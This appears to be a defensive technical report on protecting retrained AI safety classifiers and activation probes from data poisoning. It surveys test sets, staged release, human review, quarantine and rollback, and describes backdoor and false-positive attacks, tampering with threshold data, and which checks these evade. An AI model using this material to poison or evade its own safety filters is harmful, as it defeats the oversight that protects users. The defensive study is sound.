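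In the simpler models, a greedy attacker who looked only one update ahead did almost as well as one who knew all the future data. Smaller batches made the attack more effective when the attacker had to alter every label in a batch by the same amount. At an attack strength of 1, the student moved 75% of the way to the target with batches of one example and 55% with batches of ten. If half the labels in each large batch were clean and beyond the attacker's reach, the attack had to be twice as strong to make accuracy collapse.

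This attacker could intercept and rewrite labels, which is more than most users of an AI system can do, although a loop that trains directly on votes gives users nearly that much control. The study did not include any defences.

### Guarantees against an attacker who adapts

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates a certificate, which is an upper limit on the damage an attacker can do by any method. Tests can show only that particular attacks fail. The certificate covers an attacker who watches every update and chooses the next poisoned example accordingly, whereas most earlier certificates assumed that the attacker poisons a dataset once, before training starts.

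In their setting, each new example is poisoned with a fixed probability and is otherwise a clean draw from an unchanging source. The attacker sees the model's current parameters, θ, and can choose any poisoned example z from a permitted set. The certificate limits the average loss, a measure of the model's errors, over an unlimited number of updates. To calculate it, the researchers choose a function λ(θ) that assigns a number to every possible state of the model. They then find the largest value, over all states and all permitted poison, of

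loss(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

where θ′ is the state after the next update and E means the average over what the next example might be. The changes in λ cancel out over a long run, because each update starts where the last one ended. What remains is the average loss, so it cannot exceed that largest value. Any choice of λ gives a valid certificate, but a poor choice gives one too high to be useful.

For example, in the one-dimensional model, let the loss be the centre's position, c, and let λ(c) = c/[η(1 − ν)]. The expected step is at most η[νr − (1 − ν)c], so the expected rise in λ is at most νr/(1 − ν) − c. Adding the loss, c, gives a sum of at most νr/(1 − ν) for every position of the centre. This bound equals the earlier drift limit, but the argument now covers every attack that stays within r, including unknown ones.

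Bose and colleagues found ways to compute certificates, which are upper limits on the damage poisoning can do, for two kinds of learner. One estimates an average and adds random noise to its updates as a defence. The other is a linear classifier with regularisation, which penalises large weights and so stops them from growing without limit. The team tested the classifier on three image datasets with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, and none of the attacks they tried did more damage than the certified limit.

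The researchers also used the certificates to choose settings. They looked for learning rates and penalties that kept both the ordinary loss and the certified worst case low on related tasks, then used those settings on a new task. Both the certificates and the attacks showed that poor settings left the classifier open to attack.

The test closest to a safety classifier involved a reward model, which scores how helpful or correct an AI system's answer is. BERT, a pretrained language model that was kept fixed, turned each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and a linear model learned to predict the score from them. The linear probe in Anthropic's two-step filter has a similar form, so a certificate of this kind might be possible if an operator retrained such a probe on user traffic.

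Fine-tuning a whole classifier is much further from the case these calculations cover. They rely on the simple form of a linear model's updates, while fine-tuning changes millions or billions of weights that interact with one another. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work.

Even for a linear model, the guarantee is narrower than an operator might want. It covers only the average loss, so a backdoor that affects one message in a million could exist without violating it. It also assumes a given share of poisoned training data, so a certificate for 5% poison would not apply if synthetic expansion turned one captured message into a sixth of the training set.

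### Starting from the last version or from a trusted base

An operator can limit how far drift accumulates by choosing where each round of training starts. A round can either continue from the last version with new examples, or return to a base model that never trained on user traffic and retrain it on a chosen set of data. No published experiment seems to compare the two for a safety classifier under attack, but the simpler models suggest how poison from earlier rounds would persist in each.

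When the operator resumes training, the effect of old poison persists in the weights, even if nobody kept the examples that caused it. It fades only as later training counteracts it. In the one-dimensional model with a learning rate of 0.01, the effect of a burst of poison halves with every 69 clean messages. It fades this fast because every clean message in that model bears on the one thing the detector has learned. In Wang and colleagues' case with 10,000 features, only clean examples that contain a feature can correct what the detector has wrongly learned about it. A backdoor might last indefinitely, because ordinary users have no reason to send the feature that the attacker chose.

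Retraining from a trusted base discards the poisoned weights, but the new version will learn from the poisoned examples again if they are still in the stored training set. The advantage is that once the operator finds and deletes those examples, they do not affect the next version, because it starts from weights that were never trained on them.

| Starting point | Training data | Where old poison persists |
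|---|---|---|
| Last version | New examples only | In the weights, until later examples counteract it |
| Last version | All examples so far | In both the weights and the data |
| Trusted base | All examples so far | In the data, until somebody deletes it |
| Trusted base | Recent examples and a fixed trusted set | In the data, until it is too old to include |

Training only on recent examples forces an attacker to keep sending poison. If the attacker placed 27 examples a week, as in the earlier illustration, and the filter retrained only on the last five weeks of traffic, the training set would never contain more than about 135 of them. The filter would also get worse at catching older jailbreaks unless the operator kept examples of them in the trusted set.

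A fixed trusted set also ensures that the training data always includes clean examples. If it always made up at least 80% of the data, the drift in the one-dimensional model could not exceed 0.25r, even if every example from traffic were poisoned. A trusted set protects better against a gradual shift than against a backdoor, which depends less on the attacker's share of the data.

If the current filter still selects or labels the training data, each update depends partly on the last, even when training restarts from a trusted base. To remove that dependence, the operator would need labels from another source or from the base itself.

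Retraining a safety classifier from scratch may be practical. Kloft and Laskov ruled out doing so after every message, but a classifier that changes once a week has more time, and Anthropic has created new ones in less than an hour. Operators of systems that update after every message can also keep a way to undo the updates. AdaptiveGuard's operator, for example, could discard its added weights and return to the original filter at any time. The filter would then also lose everything it had learned from real attacks, unless the operator had kept those examples and could train on them again.

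## Frozen test sets and staged release

An operator who retrains from a trusted base still has to decide whether each new version is fit to release. Developers use two different safeguards for this, both called canaries after the birds that warned miners of gas.

A frozen test set is a fixed collection of labelled examples that no version of the classifier trains on and every version must pass. Bursztein called it a golden dataset and recommended filling it with curated attacks and normal content that represent what the system handles. In a staged release, a new version handles a small share of live traffic before taking over the rest. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes this as a partial, temporary deployment that engineers compare with the rest of the service.

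Before releasing a new version to any users, the operator tests it on a frozen set of examples whose correct labels are known. A staged release exposes the new version to requests that nobody thought to test, but those requests arrive without labels. Between these two steps, the operator can use shadow running, in which the old and new versions judge the same traffic but only the old version's decisions take effect.

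### What a frozen test set can detect

A frozen test set easily detects broad damage. The poison that made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail would cause about 1,800 errors in a test of 5,000 legitimate messages.

The targeted false positives that Huang and colleagues produced are much harder to see. Suppose a test set contains 5,000 harmless requests in the same proportions as real traffic, and the filter normally blocks 1% of them. Poisoning then makes it block 98% of harmless requests on a topic that makes up 0.1% of traffic. The overall false positive rate rises by

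0.001 × (0.98 − 0.01) = 0.00097

or about 0.1 percentage point. The standard error, which measures how much the result would vary between random test sets of this size, is

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 5,000) = 0.0014

or 0.14 points. The filter now blocks about 55 test items instead of 50, and an unpoisoned filter could easily block 57 on a different sample. For the rise to equal two standard errors, the test would need about 42,000 harmless items. For a topic that makes up 0.01% of traffic, it would need about 4.2 million.

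Testing both versions on the same items removes some of this noise. If nothing else had changed, the operator would see five new errors. But retraining normally changes some decisions in both directions, so these five are easy to miss unless somebody reads the newly blocked items and notices that they share a topic.

Filters can fail in this way without an attacker. In April 2025, a machine-learning model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, marked legitimate emails as spam for two days. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*, the error particularly affected emails with links to Adobe, apparently because they resembled spam. Such emails are presumably a small share of all mail, so the overall error rate may hardly have changed. Borncity's *Exchange Online* reports that a model in the same service began flagging mail from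 Gmail accounts the day after Microsoft fixed the first error, and continued until about the start of May.

### Tests by topic, format and name

A slice test is a small group of test items with its own pass mark. The items share a topic, a format, or a named person, company or product. In the example above, 20 harmless requests on the affected topic would be enough, because a healthy filter would usually block none of them and the poisoned one would block 19 or 20. A slice of 20 can also reveal weaker attacks, such as Huang and colleagues' attack on high-school biology questions, which blocked 47% of them and so would block about nine of the 20.

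*HateCheck* (2020) shows how to design such tests for a content filter. Its developers interviewed people from civil society groups and reviewed earlier research, then wrote separate tests for different kinds of hateful text and for harmless text that uses similar words, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. The academic and commercial models they tested all had serious weaknesses and appeared too sensitive to particular keywords and phrases. Poisoning can teach a filter the same kind of false association.

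The number of slices grows quickly. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) used 27 tests in each of nine languages and 25 in Mandarin, or 268 in all, for hate speech alone. The training data for HaloGuard 1.0, an openly available filter, covered 2,940 safety subcategories and 46 languages. Testing every combination would take 135,240 slices. Dividing each slice by the five text formats that Huang and colleagues targeted would raise the number to 676,200, and 20 test items per slice would bring the total to 13.5 million items. The set would still leave out the names of companies, medicines and people, because no complete list of them exists.

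With so many slices, some will fail by chance. If a filter wrongly blocks each harmless item with an independent 1% chance, it will block three or more of a slice's 20 items in about one slice in a thousand. An operator who treated that as a failure would get about 135 false alarms from 135,240 slices at every release. Requiring five blocked items for a failure would nearly eliminate these alarms and still catch the biology attack about 99% of the time. It is harder to write the items and guess which slices an attacker might choose. An operator might start with the requests that most users depend on and those that already score close to the threshold.

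### Backdoors and Anthropic's poisoning study

A frozen test set can miss a backdoor because its items are unlikely to contain the trigger that the attacker chose. In a study at Anthropic, *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained filters for biological harm on about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples and added as many as 32 harmful examples mislabelled as harmless. About 32 were enough to create a reliable backdoor at every training set size, although they made up only 0.1% of the largest set.

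The researchers also tried the attack on an internal Anthropic filter, with one training run for each amount of poison. With 32 mislabelled examples, the backdoor worked on 67 of 100 test items, and with 128 it worked on all 100.

Fixed tests did not reliably detect the poisoning. The poisoned filters clearly lost protection against some sets of known attacks but lost little or none against others, and neither poisoned version of the internal filter missed many more attacks than the clean one. Bowers and colleagues concluded that a developer might well release such a filter. They acknowledged that human red-teamers, who adapt their attacks, might notice a weakness that the fixed tests missed.

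The attacker in this study was an insider who could edit the training data and choose its labels. The researchers therefore suggest that companies restrict internal access to that data. An outside user normally controls only the text of a message, so 32 is not an estimate of how many messages an outsider would need. The figure is more relevant to a retraining loop that accepts users' votes as labels without checking them.

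### How a test set ages, leaks and wears out

A frozen test set becomes outdated as traffic changes. A filter can keep passing tests based on old jailbreaks while it misses new ones. Operators can watch for changes in traffic by comparing recent inputs with earlier ones. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested automatic detection of such changes on four safety classifiers. The method detected 91.5% of the changes and raised a false alarm on 5.6% of unchanged comparison streams. An alarm would suggest that the frozen test no longer resembles the traffic, but somebody would still have to write and label better tests.

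Leakage occurs when test items, or close copies of them, enter the training data, so the filter can pass by having memorized the answers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B, an open filter, scored 91.0% on public test prompts and 33.8% on 145 new ones. Leakage could explain some of that difference, but the new test was also harder, because a professional context hid the purpose of its prompts, while the public ones were openly harmful.

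*GuardNet* (2026) found a more extreme gap. A widely used detector, protectai-v2, got a perfect score on a benchmark that overlapped with public data and an F1 score of zero on 200 examples it had not seen. Memorisation is again a plausible cause, but the mismatch in task may also have contributed, since the detector was built to recognise prompt injection and the 200 examples are plainly worded harmful and harmless requests.

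Synthetic expansion makes leakage more likely. If an operator trains a filter on 200 variants of a captured attack and then tests it on the original, a good result is weak evidence that the filter will catch other attacks. The operator therefore has to assign each captured attack to training or testing before expanding it. Dividing the data by author, as Cunningham and colleagues did with their red-teamers, is safer because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other.

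Even careful checks can miss copies of test items in training data. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, removed thousands of training conversations whose prompt matched a test item. They later found 763 distinct test items in other user messages, spread across 810 of the conversations they had used.

A test set also becomes less reliable with use, because each result gives the developers some information about it. An automatic loop can over-tune to the test by retraining until a version passes. Suppose the limit on the false positive rate is 1.2%, and each candidate's true rate is 1.4%. A candidate has about an 11% chance of passing a test of 5,000 harmless items by luck. After ten attempts, the chance that at least one has passed could be as high as 70%.

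Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculated how large a test set must be to guard against this. To measure one model's accuracy within a margin ε, with a probability of at most δ of a misleading result, a test needs

n = ln(1/δ) / 2ε²

labelled items. To test H models without telling the developers the results, the operator replaces δ with δ/H. If the developers learn whether each model passed, up to 2ᴴ different sequences of results could have influenced their choices, so the operator uses δ/2ᴴ instead. With a margin of one percentage point and δ at 1 in 10,000, the formula gives:

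| Use of the test set | Labelled items needed |
|---|---|
| One version | 46,000 |
| 32 versions, results kept from the developers | 63,000 |
| 32 versions, developers learn each pass or fail | 157,000 |
| 52 versions (weekly releases for a year), developers learn each pass or fail | 226,000 |

These numbers guarantee the result even if the developers exploit every answer in the worst possible way, so a smaller test set will often be enough. Widening the margin to five points cuts the third row to about 6,300. Using a fresh test set for every version would avoid reuse but require more examples. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a total of 380,000 examples for ten models, even with δ at 1 in 100.

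Renggli and colleagues' system counts how often developers have used a test set and prompts them to replace it when it reaches its usage limit. They can then use the old set to build new models. An operator of a safety classifier could also keep a reserve test set whose results never reach the people or programs that train the classifier.

### Adding new tests

The test set eventually needs examples of new attacks, and deployment traffic is an obvious source. But if the update loop can edit the test set, an attacker can poison it too. A harmless request labeled "disallowed" would then count against every classifier version that correctly allowed it.

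One way to avoid this is to add new tests in dated batches, after people have checked the labels, and prevent the retraining loop from changing or deleting earlier batches. Each batch should have its own pass mark, or good results on this month's attacks could hide a decline on last year's. Some old labels will turn out to be wrong, and the operator's rules will sometimes change, so staff need a way to retire items. Recording who retired each item and why would make it harder to remove an inconvenient test quietly.

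A HaloGuard co-author has proposed a similar system on Manifund, a website where researchers seek funding. The system would record where each item came from and whether any filter had trained on it. Uncertain attacks would stay in quarantine until someone reviewed them, and the project would reject any version if test data had leaked into its training. To succeed, a version would have to cut attack success by at least 30% without raising the false positive rate by more than one percentage point or lowering recall on older attacks by more than two. The proposal had raised no money when it was posted, so it offers no evidence that the system works.

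### Shadow running

Shadow running can find damage in slices of traffic that nobody listed. Suppose an operator runs the old and new filters on the same 10 million harmless conversations, of which 10,000 concern the poisoned topic. The new filter blocks about 9,700 more conversations on that topic than the old one. If ordinary retraining also makes it newly block 20,000 conversations on other topics, about a third of all newly blocked conversations will concern the poisoned topic, which makes up 0.1% of traffic. A reviewer who read 200 of the newly blocked conversations at random would find about 65 on that topic.

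Overall rates can hide such disagreements. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, one filter design refused 0.038% of production queries and another refused 0.036%, but these rates don't show whether the two designs refused the same queries. The system built by Renggli and colleagues can limit the share of decisions that change between versions, and their example allows up to 10%. That would be far too loose here, because the poison changes only about 0.1% of decisions. Such a limit also doesn't identify which decisions changed.

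The reviewers should also look at newly allowed conversations, since these may include attacks that the old filter caught. Shadow running is unlikely to reveal a backdoor before the attacker uses it. It also can't show how users would have reacted to the new filter, because the conversation continues whenever the old filter allows a request, even if the new one would have blocked it.

### Staged release

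A staged release limits the damage from faults that earlier tests missed. The security company CrowdStrike adopted this approach for its rapid detection updates after one crashed Windows computers in July 2024. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to code that supplied only 20 values to a new type of detection rule with 21 input fields. The Hacker News (2024) reports that several layers of testing missed the mismatch, partly because the tests and the first rules accepted any value in the last field. The 19 July update was the first to require a specific value. Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update* describes the company's plan to send future updates to gradually larger groups of computers, starting with a canary deployment.

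For a filter that handles 100 million conversations a week, sending 5% of them to the new version would cut the extra wrongful refusals on the poisoned topic from about 97,000 a week to 4,850. The operator would have to measure the two versions separately, because a combined failure rate can make a fault in the new one hard to see. In Google's example, a new version that fails on 20% of requests but handles only 5% of traffic raises the failure rate for the whole service by just one percentage point.

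With 5 million conversations a week, a rise of even 0.1 percentage points in the share of blocked requests would be far larger than random variation. But live traffic has no labels, and a filter that had just learned to catch a new attack would also block more. To distinguish this improvement from poisoning, the operator needs to read a sample of the blocked conversations or wait for appeals.

Google also warns against testing a new version by replacing the old one completely and comparing results before and after. People use many services differently on weekdays and weekends, so the traffic may change along with the software. Running both versions at the same time avoids this problem, but the two groups of traffic can still affect each other. A user whose request is blocked by the new filter might rephrase it and send it to the old one. Keeping each account on one version would prevent most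 of this.

### Comparison with a fixed older version

Shadow running and staged release usually compare a new version with the previous one. *Canary analysis* (2018), an article on the tool Google uses for such comparisons, explains that the tool checks whether the new version is meaningfully worse than the current one, but does not try to establish whether either is healthy. If both are slightly poisoned, the comparison may not reveal a problem.

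Suppose each weekly update raises the share of harmless requests that a filter blocks by 0.05 percentage points. On a test of 5,000 harmless items, that is two or three more errors a week, too few to notice. After a year the rate has risen by 2.6 points, and the filter makes about 180 errors instead of 50. Comparing the filter with its version from a year earlier would make the change obvious. A similar comparison could have exposed the gradual attack on the Abilene traffic detector.

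The older version is most useful if it dates from before the filter began training on user traffic. An operator can store its results on the frozen test set and also run it in shadow on current traffic, where it may reveal drift on requests that the test lacks. The two versions will disagree more over time, and many disagreements will be improvements, such as new jailbreaks that only the current filter catches. Harmless requests that the old version allowed and the current one blocks are therefore a better place to look for drift. Fixed limits on error rates also help because they don't depend on any earlier version being sound.

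### When the main model changes

A filter that reads only text gives the same message the same score until its operator changes the filter. A linear probe reads the main model's internal activity, so if a developer updates that model, an unchanged probe can start to score the same message differently.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, froze the probes and tested them after 12 kinds of update to the models. Duan measured ranking with AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save computing power, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. Probes for private information were the most fragile. Their AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests, compared with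 8% for probes that predicted refusals.

A model update can make a filter fail even if the filter still ranks prompts correctly. If an update raises every score by the same amount, harmful prompts still score above harmless ones, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Shire and Kim tested this by setting each probe's threshold to block 1% of harmless prompts and then replacing the main model with a later public version. They ran 18 such tests in two groups of nine. In the first group, the false positive rate at least doubled in eight tests. In the second, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The groups differed in both the kind of update and the format of the input, so either or both could explain the difference in results.

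In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC fell by less than 0.006. In the test where the false positive rate fell, the probe caught 37% of harmful prompts, down from 74%. All 18 probes would have met Duan's criteria, which measure only ranking. Updates intended to make the main model safer could be especially disruptive. In one comparison, a short round of safety fine-tuning raised the false positive rate at the worst-affected layer to 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for general fine-tuning.

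Freezing a filter protects it from poisoned training data, but a probe's error rates can still change. With a frozen test set, the operator can remeasure those rates after every update to the filter or the main model. The operator has to keep the test prompts as well as the scores, because old scores can't show how the updated system will respond.

The same stored prompts can be used to correct the false positive rate. When Shire and Kim scored 1,000 harmless prompts with the updated model and reset the threshold, the rate returned to within about 4% of its target in all nine tests of the first group. Resetting the threshold did not always restore detection. In one test, the probe caught 71% of harmful prompts before the update and 63% after the reset.

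It also depends on nobody tampering with the stored prompts. A threshold that blocks 1% of 1,000 prompts sits near the tenth-highest score. When the researchers mixed in ten harmful prompts with very high scores, these took the top ten places and pushed the threshold above the score of every harmless prompt. The probe then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. Setting the threshold from unlabelled live traffic carried a similar risk. When the share of harmful prompts in that traffic rose from 1% to 5%, the probe caught only 21% to 32% of them. A surge in attacks could therefore weaken the filter without access to the stored prompts.

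Shire and Kim also simulated an attacker who controlled the update to the main model and wanted the probe to miss one category of harm. For one of three categories, the attack cut detection by at least ten percentage points in three of five runs without setting off either of two overall checks, one on ranking and one on the estimated false positive rate. A slice test caught all three of these runs, using between 47 and 99 labelled harmful prompts for each category, which in practice only the operator would hold. The researchers designed this test after seeing the attack and did not try it against an attacker who knew about it. It would protect only the categories it covered, and only while its prompts remained secret.

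## Human approval, delay and rollback

Automatic tests and staged release can stop a bad update even if nobody has read the data behind it. A human approval step adds a person who can refuse all or part of an update and who may notice a problem that no test covers. How much this helps depends on at what point in the retraining loop the review happens and how much one person can read.

### What a reviewer sees at each gate

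| Gate | What the reviewer can see | What is likely to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Captured reference examples | The original message and answer, and the sender's history if the loop keeps it | What the variant-writing model will make of the message |
| Labels | A conversation and its proposed label | The combined effect of many correctly labelled examples |
| Generated examples | Each variant, its label and the reference example behind it | Poison outside the sample, if there are too many variants to read |
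| Test results | Error rates for each slice, and the items whose verdicts changed | Backdoors, and damage to requests missing from the tests |
| Release | A summary of the earlier checks, and the new version's decisions in shadow running | The training data |

Human review takes the least time near the end of the loop, where a person can read a page of results in minutes. Review at this stage can also catch damage from any cause, including honest mistakes. But a reviewer who sees that the new version blocks more chemistry questions may not be able to tell why, and by then the poison has already shaped the classifier. Earlier reviewers can remove poison before it multiplies, but they have to read much more.

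An approval gate also has to block updates when no reviewer is available. If an update goes out automatically after two days without a reply, an attacker can get a poisoned update deployed when the reviewers are too busy to respond.

### Reading a random sample

If a share p of the examples is poisoned and a reviewer reads n of them at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned example is about

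1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Huang and colleagues placed up to 60 poisoned examples among 3,000 generated "unsafe" ones, or up to 2%. At 2%, a random review of 100 examples would have an 87% chance of including at least one poisoned example, and would include two on average. Reviewing 149 would raise the chance to 95%.

In the largest training set in Anthropic's poisoning study, 32 of about 33,000 examples were enough for a reliable backdoor. At that rate, about 0.1%, a review of 500 random examples would have a 38% chance of including a poisoned one. Reviewers would need to check about 3,100 to raise that chance to 95%.

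Seeing a poisoned example is not the same as recognising it. If the reviewer recognises only some of those that come up, the chance of catching the attack falls:

| Share of poisoned examples the reviewer recognises | 100 read, 60 of 3,000 poisoned | 500 read, 32 of 33,000 poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87% | 38% |
| 90% | 84% | 35% |
| 50% | 63% | 22% |
| 10% | 18% | 5% |

A reviewer should easily see that an ordinary law question labelled "unsafe" is an error, but will find it harder to tell that it is part of an attack, because variant-writing models also produce harmless text by accident, as Peng and colleagues found. A reviewer who finds two such questions might blame the model, delete them and approve the rest, leaving the other 58 in the training set. Finding the two helps only if somebody then traces where they came from. When the poison is correctly labelled, as in the SpamBayes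 attacks, every example can pass inspection even if the reviewer reads them all.

### Reading references before expansion

The 60 poisoned examples came from 18 poisoned references among 900. That is also 2%, so a random sample of 100 references would be about as likely to include poison as a sample of 100 variants. But at one minute each, a reviewer could read all 900 references in 15 hours, compared with 50 hours for all 3,000 variants. Reading only the 300 references for one suspect jailbreak strategy would take five hours. Rejecting a reference also stops the loop from making three or four variants from it.

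Reviewing the references instead of the variants saves more time when the loop makes more variants from each reference. If it makes 40 variants from each of 25 references, a person who takes a minute per item can read the references in 25 minutes but needs nearly 17 hours to read the variants.

One minute may not be enough to review some references, however. A captured jailbreak can be long, disguised or in a language the reviewer doesn't know, and instructions aimed at the variant-writing model may not stand out from the rest of the text. The attack can be easier to spot in the variants, since a reviewer can see that a law question is harmless without understanding the attack. An operator could therefore have people read every reference and then a few variants of each. One variant with no sign of tampering wouldn't show that its reference is safe, because the misdirection doesn't work every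 time.

### Choosing what to read

Random samples are good for estimating how much poison there is, but a reviewer can find more of it by reading the examples most likely to be wrong. Suppose half of the 33,000 examples are labelled harmless, and the operator runs an older, trusted filter over that half. If the filter blocks 1% of harmless text and 90% of harmful text, it will block about 165 correctly labelled examples and 29 of the 32 poisoned ones. A reviewer could read all 194 in an afternoon. This would work less well for examples of a new jailbreak, because the older filter's results are expected to differ from those labels.

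*Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) measured how much a limited number of expert reviews improved a malware detector. The study used 1.1 million files that people had submitted to VirusTotal over two and a half years, and the detector retrained every week, mostly on labels from antivirus scanners. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the detector caught 72% of malware without expert help, 77% with an average of 10 expert reviews a day and 89% with 80. The first 10 daily reviews added about half a percentage point each on average, and the next 70 added less than 0.2 each.

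The choice of files to review affected how much malware was caught. The system sent reviewers files that the scanners had missed and that its own model had scored as suspicious, but not highly enough to be labeled malware automatically. At a false positive rate of 0.1% and with the same 80 reviews, the full method caught 17 percentage points more malware than uncertainty sampling did.

Eighty reviews a day covered about 7% of the files in the study. No team could read that share of 100 million weekly conversations, which would be 7 million. But a retraining loop that selects its training examples before human review could come close to 7% coverage of the training set, because 7% of 10,000 examples is 700.

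### Mistakes and fatigue

That study simulated its reviewers by giving each file sent for review a verdict based on scans made at least eight months after the file first appeared. It also tested an imperfect reviewer who recognised 90% of malware and mislabelled 5% of harmless files as malware. Detection then fell from 89% to 82%, so these errors removed 7 of the 17 percentage points that review had added.

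An attacker could make the loss larger. The simulated mistakes were random, whereas a poisoner would look for examples that people tend to get wrong. The system also gave ten times the normal training weight to any file a reviewer had cleared, because a single correction would otherwise have had little effect on the model. A poisoned file that fooled the reviewer would have received the same weight.

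A simulated reviewer doesn't get tired either. Content moderators may read disturbing material for hours, and people who check training data mostly see examples with nothing wrong, so they can easily start approving them out of habit. Miller and colleagues left the comparison with real reviewers to future work, so their figures don't measure how much fatigue matters.

An operator can measure this directly by mixing known poisoned examples into the review queue and recording how many each reviewer catches. If a reviewer recognised 90% at the start of a shift and 50% at the end, the chance of catching the first attack in a sample of 100 would fall from 84% to 63%. The operator would have to remove the planted examples before training.

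### Language models as reviewers

A language model can screen all 900 references without fatigue. At the error rates that Huang and colleagues measured for their screening model, it would flag about 16 of the 18 poisoned references and 34 clean ones. A person could then read those 50 references instead of all 900, and the two poisoned references that the model missed would produce about six poisoned variants instead of 60.

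Most of the flagged references would still be clean. Bolloju's SecWest talk describes the same difficulty in a loop with automated attackers, where machines produce so many findings that people have to sort through many false alarms. A team that falls behind may start dismissing flags without reading them.

The reviewing model also reads text written by the attacker. A reference that misdirects the model that writes variants might also misdirect the reviewing model, especially if they are the same model. The operator can limit the damage by allowing the reviewer only a fixed set of verdicts, flagging the reference if it outputs anything else, and not letting it edit the training data. People who check its decisions should see the original text, since a misled model could also write a misleading summary. An attacker could still get a "clean" verdict despite these limits, so using the model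 to decide what people read first is safer than letting it approve references without human review.

### Holding new data in quarantine

An operator can also store new examples for several days before training on them. The delay gives the operator time to detect coordinated accounts and reviewers time to correct early labels. In Miller and colleagues' data, the scanners' first verdicts were often too lenient. For 29.6% of files scanned more than once, at least five more scanners labeled the file as malware at the last scan than at the first, while for only 0.25%, at least five fewer did.

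But correct labels help less when they arrive late. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 76% of malware without expert help. It caught 84% when correct labels arrived one week after each file appeared, and 80% when they took four weeks. The 84% and 80% figures are upper limits, because real scanners sometimes need longer than four weeks to recognise a file.

Jailbreaks can spread quickly once published. If people use one successfully 200 times a day, a week's quarantine allows 1,400 more successes. If daily successes start at 200 and double every day, the same week allows 25,400. A week may also be too short to find the accounts behind an attack. The studies of coordinated webmail accounts described earlier used two to four months of logs, far longer than a company could leave a serious jailbreak open.

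The length of the quarantine can depend on what is at stake. Examples that only refine how the classifier treats harmless requests can usually wait, while examples of a dangerous jailbreak might skip the quarantine if a person reads every reference and a sample of the variants.

### Temporary rules

A narrow temporary rule can reduce the harm from delaying an update. An engineer writes a rule that blocks the reported jailbreak and expires on a set date, while reviewers examine the data for the permanent update. The rule leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, so an engineer can undo it by deleting it.

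A rule that blocks a particular jailbreak offers less protection than retraining because, as Peng and colleagues found, such rules are much less effective against altered versions of an attack. People who share a jailbreak may alter it within hours, so the rule mainly provides temporary protection against those who copy it exactly. A broader rule would stop more variations but also block more harmless requests. On a service with 100 million weekly conversations, blocking 0.01% of harmless traffic would affect about 10,000 conversations a week.

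Attackers can also target the rule itself, with a submission that leads an engineer to block a common format. Users would then suffer the same kind of outage that poisoning could have caused, although the operator could end it much faster. Even an urgent rule therefore needs a quick test on harmless requests. CrowdStrike's 2024 crash came from a rapid update of detection rules rather than a retrained model.

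The operator also has to stop the rule from training the classifier indirectly. If the loop labels everything the rule blocks as disallowed, the next version will learn the rule's mistakes and keep them after the rule expires. Tagging those decisions and excluding them from training would prevent this. The rule should expire on its set date unless a person renews it, or a temporary fix could remain for years without review.

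A temporary rule with these limits seems a better response to most known jailbreaks than rushing the permanent update or leaving the jailbreak unblocked. This view is based on reasoning and on tests of the separate parts, because Peng and colleagues did not test an expiring rule together with a delayed update.

### Tracing and undoing a bad update

To be able to undo an update, an operator should save the weights, threshold, training settings and exact training set for each version of the classifier. For each training example, the operator also needs to know which captured conversation it came from, which account sent that conversation, why the loop selected it, who or what supplied the label, and which model wrote the variant.

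These records let the operator work backwards from one suspicious example, such as a harmless law question labelled "unsafe", to its reference, then to an account, and then to that account's other submissions. The operator might trace the 60 poisoned examples this way to 18 references and perhaps to a handful of senders. Without the records, somebody would have to search the whole training set for similar text.

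Reverting to an older version of the classifier is the fastest repair. But if poison entered in the third week and nobody noticed until the tenth, the last clean version is from the second week, and restoring it discards eight weeks of learning from real attacks. Temporary rules could cover the most dangerous of those attacks while the operator trains a replacement.

The replacement should start from a trusted base and leave out the suspect data, but it is hard to decide what to leave out. If the operator found 12 of the 18 poisoned references, the remaining six would still contribute about 20 poisoned examples. Discarding every reference from the affected strategy would remove all the poisoned examples, but also 282 clean examples of the jailbreak that the filter was supposed to learn.

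The poisoned version may also have affected data that the attacker never touched. While in use, it may have labelled conversations, selected others for review or supplied scores for setting a threshold. The operator has to replace those labels and scores too, or some of the damage will return with the next update.

### Whether unlearning removes poison

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training examples from a finished model without training it again. Ideally, the result matches a model trained without those examples. Much of the research concerns privacy, where a person asks a company to delete their data and the company knows exactly which data to remove.

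Poisoning is hard to undo because the operator may find only some of the bad examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that retraining, the usual standard for unlearning, fails in this case because any poison still in the data teaches the new model the same backdoor. Their method tries to remove the whole backdoor using only the examples the operator has identified. It reduced the model's accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method called SSD.

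*Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method meant to both find and remove poisoned training examples. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. This could help an operator who has seen a filter fail but does not know which examples caused it.

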